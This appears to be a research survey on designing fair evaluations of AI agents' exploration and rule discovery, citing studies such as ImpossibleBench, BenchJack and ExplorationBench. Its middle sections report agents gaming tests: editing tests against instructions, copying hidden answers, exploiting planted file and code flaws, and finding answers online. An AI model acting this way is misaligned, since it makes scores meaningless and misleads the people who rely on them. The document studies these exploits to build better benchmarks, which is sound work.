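*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this behaviour in simulated rooms with altered physics. In one room, an unseen force pushes a red ball north but pauses whenever the agent pushes or throws something. The agents could move objects and build instruments, but were told only to explore freely. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the red ball start moving by itself but continued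 with its original plan.

Not all the zeros reflect poor search. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but the judge, another OpenAI model, never accepted its evidence. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose to 28.6% when Yang and colleagues told it that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, so some of its failures came from having no indication there was anything to find.

Giving GPT-6 Astra 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help. It stopped after about 40 turns on average under either limit, and succeeded in six of 42 runs with the larger limit, compared with seven with the smaller. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that the same model's success rate on a set of simulated robot tasks rose from 25.6% to 61.5% when attempts that had run out of time were given ten times as many steps. A larger budget helps an agent that was cut off by the limit, but not one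 that stops on its own. Evaluators should therefore report how much of its budget an agent used and whether it stopped on its own.

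## Fair environments and exploits of the test itself

The measures of rule use, adaptation and search all require that an agent can raise its score only through the ability under test. This is true in a fair environment, which meets four conditions: an agent with the intended ability can solve the tasks, nothing gives the answers away, all agents get the same information and budget, and no trivial strategy wins. Evaluators can check each condition with a simple experiment.

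| Condition | Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable by the intended ability | Run a reference solution | It fails |
| No leaked answers | Score the work again with a private scorer and new data | The private score is much lower |
| Same information and budget | Give one agent the hidden information | Its score rises sharply, so any unequal access would distort comparisons |
| No trivial winning strategy | Run one agent that does nothing and another that acts at random | Either scores nearly as well as real agents |

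Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cover much of this under task validity. A task is valid when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the target capability. An impossible task violates the "if", and a shortcut violates the "only if". They pair this with outcome validity, which requires the grader to judge correctly whether the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

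### Solvable tasks

The best reference solution is a program that completes every task automatically. If it fails a task, either the task or its grader is broken. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

Faults can also appear during the test. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the logs from three of the benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in the harness or environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles probably caused a smaller share of the failures.

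A reference solution may also depend on information that agents lack. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) avoided this problem in gin rummy, a card game in which players can't see each other's hands. It measured agents against a rule-based expert program that uses only its own hand and the top of the discard pile. The trained agents received all of this and more, so they had enough information to match the expert. That doesn't guarantee that agents that small can learn to do so, and the improved champion won only about 34% of its games against the expert.

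### Hidden cards in gin rummy

The same study shows how much unequal information can distort a score. Kelidari and colleagues tested a program that chooses moves by simulating the rest of the game. Before each simulation, the program deals the cards it can't see at random. It won at most 26% of its games against the expert, whatever its search budget. A second version ran the same search from the true position, including the opponent's cards. It won 41% of its games with ten simulations per move and 85% with 120.

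A leaderboard listing both versions would show them 59 percentage points apart in apparent playing strength, even though both used the same search method.

But when Kelidari and colleagues gave the hidden cards to one of their learning agents, it played no better. An evaluator who ran only that experiment might conclude that the hidden cards didn't matter. The check therefore needs an agent that can use the extra information. A search program is a good choice because it can use the cards without learning what they mean.

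### Equal budgets and harnesses

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that scores are comparable only when evaluators fix and publish the operating system, the application versions and the harness. This is uncommon. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of their nine benchmarks had been run with the same harness on four or more of the models they studied.

Using one harness for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because a harness can suit some models better than others. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Using either harness alone would therefore have favoured one company's models, so reporting both results would be fairer.

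Agents with equal step limits can also spend unequal amounts of money. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 to run and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

### Leaked answers

Agents can recall answers from training, but answers can also leak during the test through the internet, files left in the environment, or the harness. Kapoor and colleagues found a harness leak in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where one of the official agents had real test questions among the examples in its prompt. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results.

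Cutting off the internet would prevent some leaks, but it would rule out tasks that require looking things up. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends allowing only approved sites in closed tasks. For tasks on the live web, evaluators should date each task and log the sources the agent retrieves.

A private scorer provides further protection. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a checklist that advises benchmark designers to run the grader outside the agent's environment, keep reference answers out of the agent's files, and copy the agent's work elsewhere before inspecting it. A private scorer that uses the same questions will reveal tampering, because its result will differ from the public scorer's. Detecting copied answers requires new questions, since copied answers are correct on both scorers.

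### Agents that do nothing or act at random

The airline tasks in τ-bench include requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. For these requests, the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent using GPT-4o passed 35%.

The GPT-4o agent may still have completed many tasks that required action and lost points by acting when it should have refused. The total score doesn't show this, so the evaluator should report the two kinds of task separately or require the agent to give the correct reason for refusing. Under a stricter rule in Wang and colleagues' checklist, any task that gives points to an empty response is flawed.

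A random agent can reveal less obvious problems. *CogArena* (2026) tests agents on interactive behavioural experiments, and its designers ran a script that pressed random valid keys ten times on each of ten tasks. After an early version of this check, they tightened two tests that the script had passed too easily, replaced another and dropped a fourth. In the final version, the script still averaged 0.184 on one group of measures, partly because a few statistical tests will succeed by luck. If scores on those measures are rescaled so that 0.184 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1, a score of 0.5 drops to (0.5 − 0.184) / (1 − 0.184), or about 0.39.

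Beating a random agent doesn't show that an agent is good. In gin rummy, the agents Kelidari and colleagues trained beat random play more than 99% of the time, but the expert beat each of them in at least 70% of games. Evaluators should also try a few simple fixed strategies, because random play can miss a trivial one that works. For example, repeating one action beat an exploring agent on most public games of ARC-AGI-3.

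### Planted flaws

These checks can show that a test has a flaw, but not how often agents use it. To measure this, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted flaws in 21 text games. Alongside each game, the agent could explore a simulated file system. In single-player games, the file system contained a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, or both. In two-player games, the agent could read the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The software recorded every use of a flaw without a human or AI judge.

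Each model played every game in five runs of three consecutive games. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model used a planted flaw at least once.

| Model | Solution file | Code bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Inserting text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
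| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |
| All 12 models | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 17.2 |

How often a model exploits one flaw is a poor guide to how often it exploits another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the code bugs less than any other model but inserted text into the opponent's view far more often than the rest.

In separate experiments with five models, the rate of hacking generally rose as the games became harder. It fell when the instructions forbade hacking, but not to zero. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning made little difference.

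The software counted opening the solution file as a hack, even if the agent was only looking around. Roth and colleagues also report how often each model won the games in which it didn't hack. Models hacked more in hard games, so the remaining games may have been easier than average, which would inflate the win rates of the models that hacked most.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, alters the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. The instructions give the specification priority over the tests. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measures cheating.

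For the tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing real software, the researchers checked each alteration by running the original correct fix and an empty fix, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because either fix passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems.

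Changing the wording of the instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. The loosest instructions may have caused some of the cheating, because they told the model to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which was impossible. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions no longer mentioned passing the tests. The strictest instructions, which told the model to stop and report any faulty test, reduced o3's rate only to 33%.

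Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that loss, though agents could still write code that recognised particular tests and returned the expected results.

These rates can't be applied to ordinary tasks, where an agent can also pass without cheating. A model that cheats on 76% of impossible tasks may rarely cheat on tasks it knows how to solve. Roth and colleagues' finding about difficulty is consistent with this.

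### Public and private scores

Another way to detect an exploit is to compare the score an agent is trying to raise with one it can't see. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build programs that make predictions from data. After each round, a simulated user reported the score on a public set of examples and asked for a better one. The agent's files included the answers to the public set, but a private set remained hidden.

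In a pilot study with census data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did five runs. The public score reached 100% in every run, while accuracy on the private set averaged about 81%. Each set had 200 examples. At 81% accuracy, the standard error on 200 examples is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so luck can't plausibly explain the 19-point gap.

A gap could also come from overfitting, where a program fits the public examples too closely even though the agent copied nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 inspect the code for misuse of the public answers, and people confirmed all the cases it found in the pilot.

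The main study covered 34 tasks and 13 agents, with three runs of each combination and up to 30 rounds per run. Agents exploited the public answers in 403 of the 1,326 runs (30%), and every agent except Llama 3.3 70B did so at least once. Agents with better private scores tended to exploit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. In further experiments, the first exploit came at about round 4 on average instead of round 20 when the user applied stronger pressure, and an explicit ban reduced the share of exploitative runs from 100% to 8.3%.

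Some of these exploits are worse than others. In about half of the exploitative rounds, the agent copied the public answers into its output, which does nothing to improve the program. In nearly half, it trained the program on them. Training on the answers makes the public score meaningless, but more training data can improve a program, and a user who hadn't forbidden it might not object. The GPT models' exploits were mostly copying and the Claude models' were mostly training, so their exploit rates measure somewhat different behaviour.

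### Inspecting logs

Evaluators can also look for exploits in tests not designed to provoke them. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which agents on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, found the benchmark's answers online. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

CAISI, the US government centre where Hamin and Edelman work, searched its own logs with a similar tool and had people confirm each successful case. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the problem. o3 passed two by looking up a later version of the software. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, GPT-5 found answers online three times and o3 once.

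Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models guessed at the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, but none guessed correctly. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't raise their scores because the benchmark restores the original tests before grading. A low rate of successful exploits may therefore reflect good defences rather than few attempts. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

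Exploits are far more common on some benchmarks than on others. For *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. For each log, they looked for a weakness, worked out how the agent had used it, and judged whether this made the score misleading. They found evidence of weaknesses and reward hacking in 67.0% of the Frontier Science logs and 66.7% of the AutoLab tasks.

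### Automated audits

Log inspection finds a flaw only after an agent has used it. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to find flaws in advance. It maps how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, checks for eight common types of flaw, and then tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. Its exploits must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model during the test.

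BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine. In many cases, the agent could influence the files or test results that the grader used. In other benchmarks, the agent could access the answers.

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Several of the others ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, which a small repair can't change. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the exploitable share from near 100% to under 10%. On two of them, BenchJack found no remaining exploits, though a stronger auditor might.

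Three of these studies used versions of SWE-bench and got very different rates. They tested different models and measured different things. BenchJack measured how many tasks could be exploited, and nearly all could. *ImpossibleBench* measured what a model did when it had no honest way to pass, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the impossible one-off tasks. CAISI counted the successful exploits it could detect in normal use, and found o4-mini overfitting the tests on 1% of tasks. Only a figure like CAISI's indicates how much exploits inflated a published score, and it applies only to the models and harness in the logs CAISI reviewed.

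### Unforeseen strategies and broken instructions

Surprising behaviour can be better play rather than an exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems found solutions their developers hadn't expected, and some of these were simply better play. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that went against what players learn from a young age, and went on to win the game. The poker program Libratus made bets many times larger than the pot, which professionals had associated with bad players. Move 37 and the large bets were legal and served the purpose of the game, and human players later learned from them.

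Other systems raised their scores without doing what the developers wanted. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled, hitting targets that kept reappearing. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area that the test software controlled. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought for them.

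Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards, as in CoastRunners, which require a change to the scoring, from flawed environments, as in StarCraft II, which require a change to the environment itself. They acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy.

None of these agents disobeyed an instruction, but the agents that edited tests in *ImpossibleBench* did, because every version of their instructions forbade such edits. Evaluators therefore need to know both whether an agent broke a rule and whether its result demonstrates the intended ability.

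| Case | Broke a stated rule? | Showed the intended ability? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | No | Yes | Keep the score |
| CoastRunners | No | No | Change the scoring |
| StarCraft II | No | No | Fix the environment |
| Editing tests in *ImpossibleBench* | Yes | No | Reject the score and report the breach |

Only the second question matters for the validity of a score. NIST likewise counts an unintended solution as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule and didn't know the solution was unintended. The first question matters for deciding how far to trust the agent. After correcting the scoring, a company might be happy to deploy an agent that had circled the lagoon in CoastRunners, but have doubts about one that edited files after reading an instruction not to.

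Some cases are hard to classify because the evaluator forgot to state a requirement. Researchers trained a controller to hold plasma steady in a fusion reactor, and it succeeded by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that they asked for the method never to be used again. They removed those coils from its control and retrained it successfully. The original result was valid evidence that the controller could stabilise plasma, which was the ability being tested, but not that it could do so safely.

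### Invalid, or only mislabelled?

Finding a flaw can take considerable skill. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers gave an agent the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. This gave the agent a recorded success rate of 40%, the highest to date. Earlier agents had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively. In Roth and colleagues' games, too, models often played several games before discovering a planted flaw.

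One could therefore argue that such scores do measure a real ability, but not the one the benchmark claims to test. The NetHack agent was bad at descending through a dungeon but apparently good at search. In security work, finding an unintended way in may be what the user wants. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on software, several models in CAISI's logs produced the required effect on the target server without using the vulnerability they were supposed to exploit. This is good evidence that they could disrupt the server, though not that they could exploit that vulnerability.

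A relabelled score doesn't measure flaw-finding well either. Most of the flaws BenchJack found affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, an agent that stumbles on a simple flaw affecting every task can pass all 500, while one that works out a subtle flaw affecting a single task gains one pass, although each has found only one flaw. NIST points out that comparing models by this score is also unfair, because a model that keeps to the intent of the instructions scores lower than one that doesn't, even if it could have found the same flaw.

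A score an agent gets by exploiting a flaw in the test is not valid evidence of the intended ability, and relabelling it as a search score doesn't make it a good measure of search. The log may still contain good evidence of search, because it records what the agent tried and how it found the flaw.

If an agent exploited only some of the tasks, the evaluator can still put limits on the score it would have earned without exploits. Suppose it passes 300 of 500 tasks, and the logs show that it used a flaw to pass 50 of them. Counting those 50 as failures gives 50%, but the agent might have solved some of them without the flaw. Its score without exploits is therefore between 50% and 60%, provided that the logs reveal every exploit. Rerunning the 50 tasks after repairing the flaw would narrow the range.

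An evaluator who wants to measure flaw-finding can make it the task by planting flaws of varying difficulty, telling every agent to look for them, and counting separate discoveries and the probes each discovery took. Without the instruction to look, an agent that leaves a flaw alone may have failed to find it or may have found it and chosen not to use it.

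## Experiments that separate finding a rule from using it

Even in a fair environment, an agent can fail because it never found a hidden rule or because it found the rule and applied it badly, and its score is the same either way. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator can run the same agent repeatedly on the same tasks, changing one thing each time. The evaluator can hide the rules or supply them, switch feedback on or off, and let the agent choose its own probes or choose them for it. The four settings of *AdaExploreBench* follow this design.

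| Comparison | Ability it isolates | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, or the same number of turns without it | Learning from evidence | The agent's record is longer with feedback |
| Own probes, or a fixed set | Search | The fixed set may be poor evidence for any agent |
| Own probes, or a replay of the same probes | Deciding what to try next | The replayed run may have been a lucky one |
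| Exploring and then getting the rules, or exploring only | Finding the rules | The rules may also remind the agent of things it had found |
| Complete rules from the start, or a perfect score | Rule use | The agent has had no practice with the rules |
| Several explorers whose notes go to one fixed agent | Gathering evidence | Some explorers write better notes |

Each comparison works only if nothing but the ability changes, and the last column lists other things that often change with it. Measures based on a single run avoid this problem. Park and colleagues' error count is one such measure, but it requires a map on which the evaluator knows which moves are productive.

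### The two worlds of ExplorationBench

*ExplorationBench*, published in September 2026, made most of these comparisons on ten agents, using two invented worlds whose rules contradict what the agents know from training.

AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 rules to discover. The interpreter silently combines whole numbers with 27 using XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit, so the command EMIT(100) prints 127. PLUCK, which picks an item from a list, counts positions from one, not from zero as documented in the manual. SHATTER multiplies, but there is no command for addition, so programs have to build it out of other operations.

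AlienLogic is a system of formal proof with 24 altered rules. One of them allows a proof to cite each premise only once. Some of its theorems have no proof under the altered rules, and an agent gets credit for those only if it declines to prove them.

Every agent starts with a manual for the ordinary version of the language or logic, so the manual is wrong about the altered rules. The agent also gets ten worked examples in AlienCode or eight in AlienLogic. It then explores for four rounds, submitting up to 12 programs or proofs per round and reading the results.

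Before the first round and after each round, the designers copy the conversation and switch off the tools in the copies. In the copies, the agent states what it believes the rules are and attempts 70 tasks held out from exploration, three times each. An interpreter or proof checker marks the answers. The designers then discard the copies so the agent can't learn from the test.

The six conditions differ in what happens after the worked examples:

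| Condition | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nothing more before the tasks |
| No tools | Extra turns to think, but no results |
| Fixed probes | The results of randomly generated programs or proofs, the same for every agent |
| Replayed probes | The results of the probes from its own best run |
| Own probes | The results of probes it chooses itself |
| Open book | The complete rules, either before exploring or afterwards |

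Each agent explored three times per world with its own probes and once in each of the other conditions. The designers' main score is the best final result of those three runs.

### Who should choose the probes?

In AlienCode, the median agent solved 67.4% of the held-out tasks with its own probes, 41.2% with replayed probes and 5.7% with fixed ones. When agents thought without feedback instead of exploring, they all scored between 0.5% and 11.0%. Such thinking could even reduce accuracy. Kimi K3 stated 16 rules correctly from the worked examples alone, but only one of them after four rounds of thinking with no new evidence.

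In AlienLogic, by contrast, the agent did about as well with replayed probes as with its own (a median difference of 0.2 points), but replayed probes beat fixed ones by a median of 22.1 points. Good evidence improved the results, whether or not the agent chose it itself.

Researchers who study human learning use the same kind of control. In a "yoked" group, each person practises in the order that somebody else chose. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* explains that if people who choose their own practice order do better than people given a random order, the yoked group shows whether they chose a better order or choosing itself helped.

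Choosing its own probes could plausibly help an agent. *Do it yourself* (2025) points out that, from a purely rational perspective, it makes no difference who carries out a test, provided that it addresses the learner's own hypotheses or more informative ones. A replayed probe addresses the hypotheses the agent had in an earlier run. Suppose that in the first run the agent suspected that PLUCK counts from one, and wrote a program to check. If in the replay it suspects the printing command instead, the same output may not answer its question.

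However, the AlienCode gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The 67.4% is the median of each agent's best result from three runs, while each replay was a single run. Averaging each agent's three runs first gives a median of 43.0%, almost the same as the 41.2% for replays. An agent given the probes from its best run therefore did about as well as it did in a typical run of its own.

Perhaps the best run's probes were unusually good, but losing the ability to choose probes cancelled that advantage. Or perhaps they were ordinary probes that the agent happened to interpret well, in which case choosing probes adds little. Chance clearly plays a part, since Hy4 preview ended at 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7% in three replays of the same probes. To settle the question, an evaluator could replay every run several times, not just the best one, and compare the averages.

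The AlienLogic result is easier to interpret. Its replays matched the best of three runs, so the selected evidence must have been valuable in itself.

### Why "told minus discovered" fails

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show a problem with measuring how much an agent loses by having to find the rules as the difference between its accuracy with and without them. The table gives the model's accuracy before exploring and at the end of its best run, with and without the complete rules.

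| | AlienCode, not told | AlienCode, told | AlienLogic, not told | AlienLogic, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exploring | 11.0% | 69.5% | 51.0% | 95.7% |
| After exploring | 88.1% | 91.9% | 76.7% | 97.6% |

Subtracting Sol's score when it had to discover the rules from its score when it was told them does not reliably measure how much it failed to find. The difference is 95.7 − 76.7 = 19.0 points in AlienLogic, which is plausible, but 69.5 − 88.1 = −18.6 points in AlienCode. A negative difference would mean that Sol found more than all of the AlienCode rules, but it stated 28 of the 31.

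The negative number arises because exploring gave Sol practice as well as rules. It had written dozens of programs and seen what they printed, while the agent that received the rules at the start had only the worked examples. The bottom row of the table makes it possible to separate the two effects:

- rules still missing = (explored, then told) − (explored only)
- practice = (explored, then told) − (told only)

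Subtracting the second line from the first gives "told minus discovered". For Sol, that is 3.8 − 22.4 = −18.6 in AlienCode and 20.9 − 1.9 = 19.0 in AlienLogic. The subtraction is nearly right in AlienLogic only because Sol already scored close to 100% when told the rules, so practice could improve its score very little. An evaluator couldn't have known this from the two original scores alone.

A better measure of discovery is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved by exploring. Sol achieved 95% in AlienCode, or (88.1 − 11.0) / (91.9 − 11.0), and 55% in AlienLogic, or (76.7 − 51.0) / (97.6 − 51.0). These figures may still understate what Sol found, since a rule sheet can also help an agent that discovered a rule and then lost track of it.

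Sol's worst run in AlienCode scored 73.8%, above the 69.5% it scored when given only the rules, so luck doesn't explain its result. Seven of the ten agents did better in their best run than when given only the rules, but only five did better on average. Agents benefited more consistently when they explored first and then received the rules, beating their own rules-only score in 26 of 30 runs, by a median of 14.5 points.

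Exploration can also lower an agent's score. Seed2.1 Pro scored 62.9% with the rules alone and 56.7% when it explored before reading them, a "practice" effect of −6.2 points. It may have drawn false conclusions while exploring and kept using some of them even after reading the correct rules.

Exploring leaves the agent with a long record of programs and their true outputs. Any benefit from practice may come from those examples rather than from the experience of writing the programs. Giving the complete rules and another agent's record to an agent that hasn't explored would separate these explanations.

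### The same objection to Donders

Psychologists have argued about this kind of subtraction for much longer. In 1868 the Dutch ophthalmologist Franciscus Donders proposed measuring how long a mental step takes by adding it to a task and timing the difference. In the example from W. W. Norton's *The Psychological Story*, people react either to any light or only to a light of a particular colour, and the extra time is how long they take to identify the colour. In *Donders is dead*, Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015) call this idea a central tenet of cognitive neuroscience.

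If a person takes 220 milliseconds to react to any light and 300 to react only to a red one, then identifying the colour takes 80 milliseconds, provided that everything else stays the same. But a person who must sometimes not press the button may also be more cautious about pressing it, and the 80 milliseconds would then include the delay from that caution.

"Pure insertion" is the assumption that adding a step leaves the others unchanged. *Mind the gap* gives a case where it fails. Brain-imaging studies of creativity often compare problems that people solve through sudden insight with problems they solve by analysis. Insight also involves getting stuck and then seeing the problem in a new way, so the two conditions differ in several processes. Telling an agent the rules also differs in several ways from letting it find them.

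According to *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001), researchers usually leave pure insertion untested, but it can be tested with four tasks: a basic one, one with step B added, one with step C added, and one with both. If pure insertion holds and the total time is the sum of the step times, adding B increases the total by the same amount whether or not C is present.

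Sol's four AlienCode scores form the same design, measured in points instead of milliseconds. Supplying the rules added 58.5 points before exploration and only 3.8 after it. If the effects added up, an agent that explored and was given the rules would have scored 11.0 + 58.5 + 77.1 = 146.6%. It is unsurprising that the effects don't add up, since exploring and reading the rules provide much of the same information.

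Sternberg also warns against checking whether the separate gains sum to the total when an evaluator has only three conditions, each adding something to the one before, because they always will. Sol gained 77.1 + 3.8 = 80.9 points going from the starting point to "explored" and then to "explored, then told". Going through "told" instead, it gained 58.5 + 22.4, which is also 80.9. Exploration added 77.1 points on the first route and 22.4 on the second, so an evaluator who reports only one of these figures should also say what the agent already had.

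Sternberg's alternative, which he introduced in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), is to keep the task the same and look for changes that affect one part of the process but not the other. With agents, cutting the number of probes should make rules harder to find, and longer programs should make them harder to use. Suppose an agent finds the necessary rules 90% of the time with many probes and 60% with few, and uses them correctly 80% of the time in short programs and 50% in long ones. If finding and using are independent, its success rates are:

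| | Short programs | Long programs |
|---|---|---|
| Many probes | 72% | 45% |
| Few probes | 48% | 30% |

Having few probes lowers the success rate by 24 points on short programs and 15 on long ones, but it removes a third of the successes in both. When success requires both finding the rule and using it, the evaluator should therefore compare ratios. Unequal ratios would suggest that the two steps aren't separate, for example because probing also gives practice.

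### Stating a rule and applying it

Asking the agent what it has found avoids subtraction. In AlienCode, when agents had correctly stated every rule a task required, they solved the task in 73.4% of 647 task-run combinations. More than a quarter of these attempts therefore failed for some reason other than a rule missing from the agent's report.

In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY*, agents infer hidden rules from demonstrations and then act on them over many steps. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) also found that having to carry out a process was a separate difficulty from inferring the rules, while changing the surface wording made very little difference.

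Agents' reports are an imperfect guide to what they can do, though. Agents solved 34.6% of AlienCode tasks when they had stated one of the required rules incorrectly. In 26 of 30 runs, a rule that the agent had once stated correctly later disappeared from its report, yet accuracy on the tasks requiring such rules rose from 11.4% to 16.9%. The reports are more useful across whole runs, where the number of rules stated correctly correlated with final accuracy at 0.85.

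A single missing rule can also matter more than many known ones. In one run, Kimi K3 correctly stated 14 rules after the second round and 22 after the fourth, but its accuracy fell from 15.2% to 5.7%. One task asked for a function that returns the last item of a list. Kimi K3 correctly chose position 0 for the last item and wrote 0 as 27, which works outside functions because 27 XOR 27 is 0. Inside a function, the interpreter uses 53 instead of 27, so it read 27 as 46, a position beyond the end of the list. In another run, Kimi K3 wrote 53 and passed. Of the 70 tasks, 69 depend on this rule about numbers inside functions.

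A measure of rule discovery also has to avoid counting successful use as discovery. *Learn2Play Bench* labels the evidence that agents discovered each game's rules but doesn't add up the labels, because some of its criteria mix discovering a rule with using it successfully.

### Runs that differ by 73 points

Kimi K3's three AlienCode runs scored from 5.7% to 79.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's scored from 6.2% to 79.0%. Chance in answering the held-out tasks can't explain these gaps, because when an agent answered the same tasks three times after the same exploration, the standard deviation was at most 4.7 points. The amount of exploration can't explain them either, because every run used at least 45 of its 48 tool calls.

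Much of the variation seems to come from the rules for two commands, PLUCK and CARVE, which count positions differently from the way the manual describes. CARVE cuts a section out of a list. At least one of the two commands is involved in 51 of the 70 tasks. Accuracy rose by 30 points or more between two tests 13 times, and in 12 of those cases the agent had just stated the CARVE rule correctly for the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol found both rules in its first round, helped by one program whose outputs all contradicted the manual, and its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 81.9%.

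Most AlienCode tasks depend on the same few rules, so whether an early probe happens to reveal them decides how a run goes. The large differences between runs are therefore partly a result of AlienCode's design. In AlienLogic, the largest difference between two runs of one agent was 20.9 points.

More exploration can also undo earlier progress. Six of the 30 AlienCode runs ended at least three points below an earlier result. In AlienLogic, Gemini 3.8 Flash at first correctly declined to prove a theorem that would have required citing one premise twice. It later inferred that copying the premise would get around the ban on citing it twice. Copying works for simple premises but not for the compound one in that theorem. The model's overall accuracy fell from 61.4% to 54.3% in that round.

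### Best of three or average?

With runs this variable, the ranking of the agents depends on how the evaluator combines them. These are five of the ten agents in AlienCode:

| Agent | Best | Average | Worst | Rank by best | Rank by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% | joint 3 | 6 |
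| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% | joint 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.7% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 6 | 3 |

The best score also depends on the number of runs. An erratic agent might score 79 in a third of its runs and 6 in the rest, while a steady agent always scores 64. The erratic agent's best score in *n* runs averages 79 − 73 × (2/3)ⁿ. This is 30.3 for one run, 57.4 for three and 69.4 for five, so on average the steady agent is ahead after three runs and behind after five. The result also varies between evaluations. In about 30% of three-run evaluations, the erratic agent's best score would be 6.

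Taking the best run makes sense for a user who can start several runs and recognise the successful one, for example by testing the programs. Someone who can do only one run should look at the average and the worst result. *ExplorationBench* states that its main score doesn't measure reliability, and it publishes all three runs. It also acknowledges that three runs are too few to estimate the variation precisely.

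This affects another finding, that an agent's rank in one world barely predicts its rank in the other (rank correlation 0.35). Grok 4.6 came fifth in AlienCode and first in AlienLogic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for third in AlienCode and came last in AlienLogic. But eight of the ten best scores in AlienLogic lie between 73.8% and 81.0%, and Grok's three runs spanned 15.3 points. Some of the differences in rank are probably due to chance, so the low correlation is only modest evidence that exploring a language and exploring a logic require different abilities.

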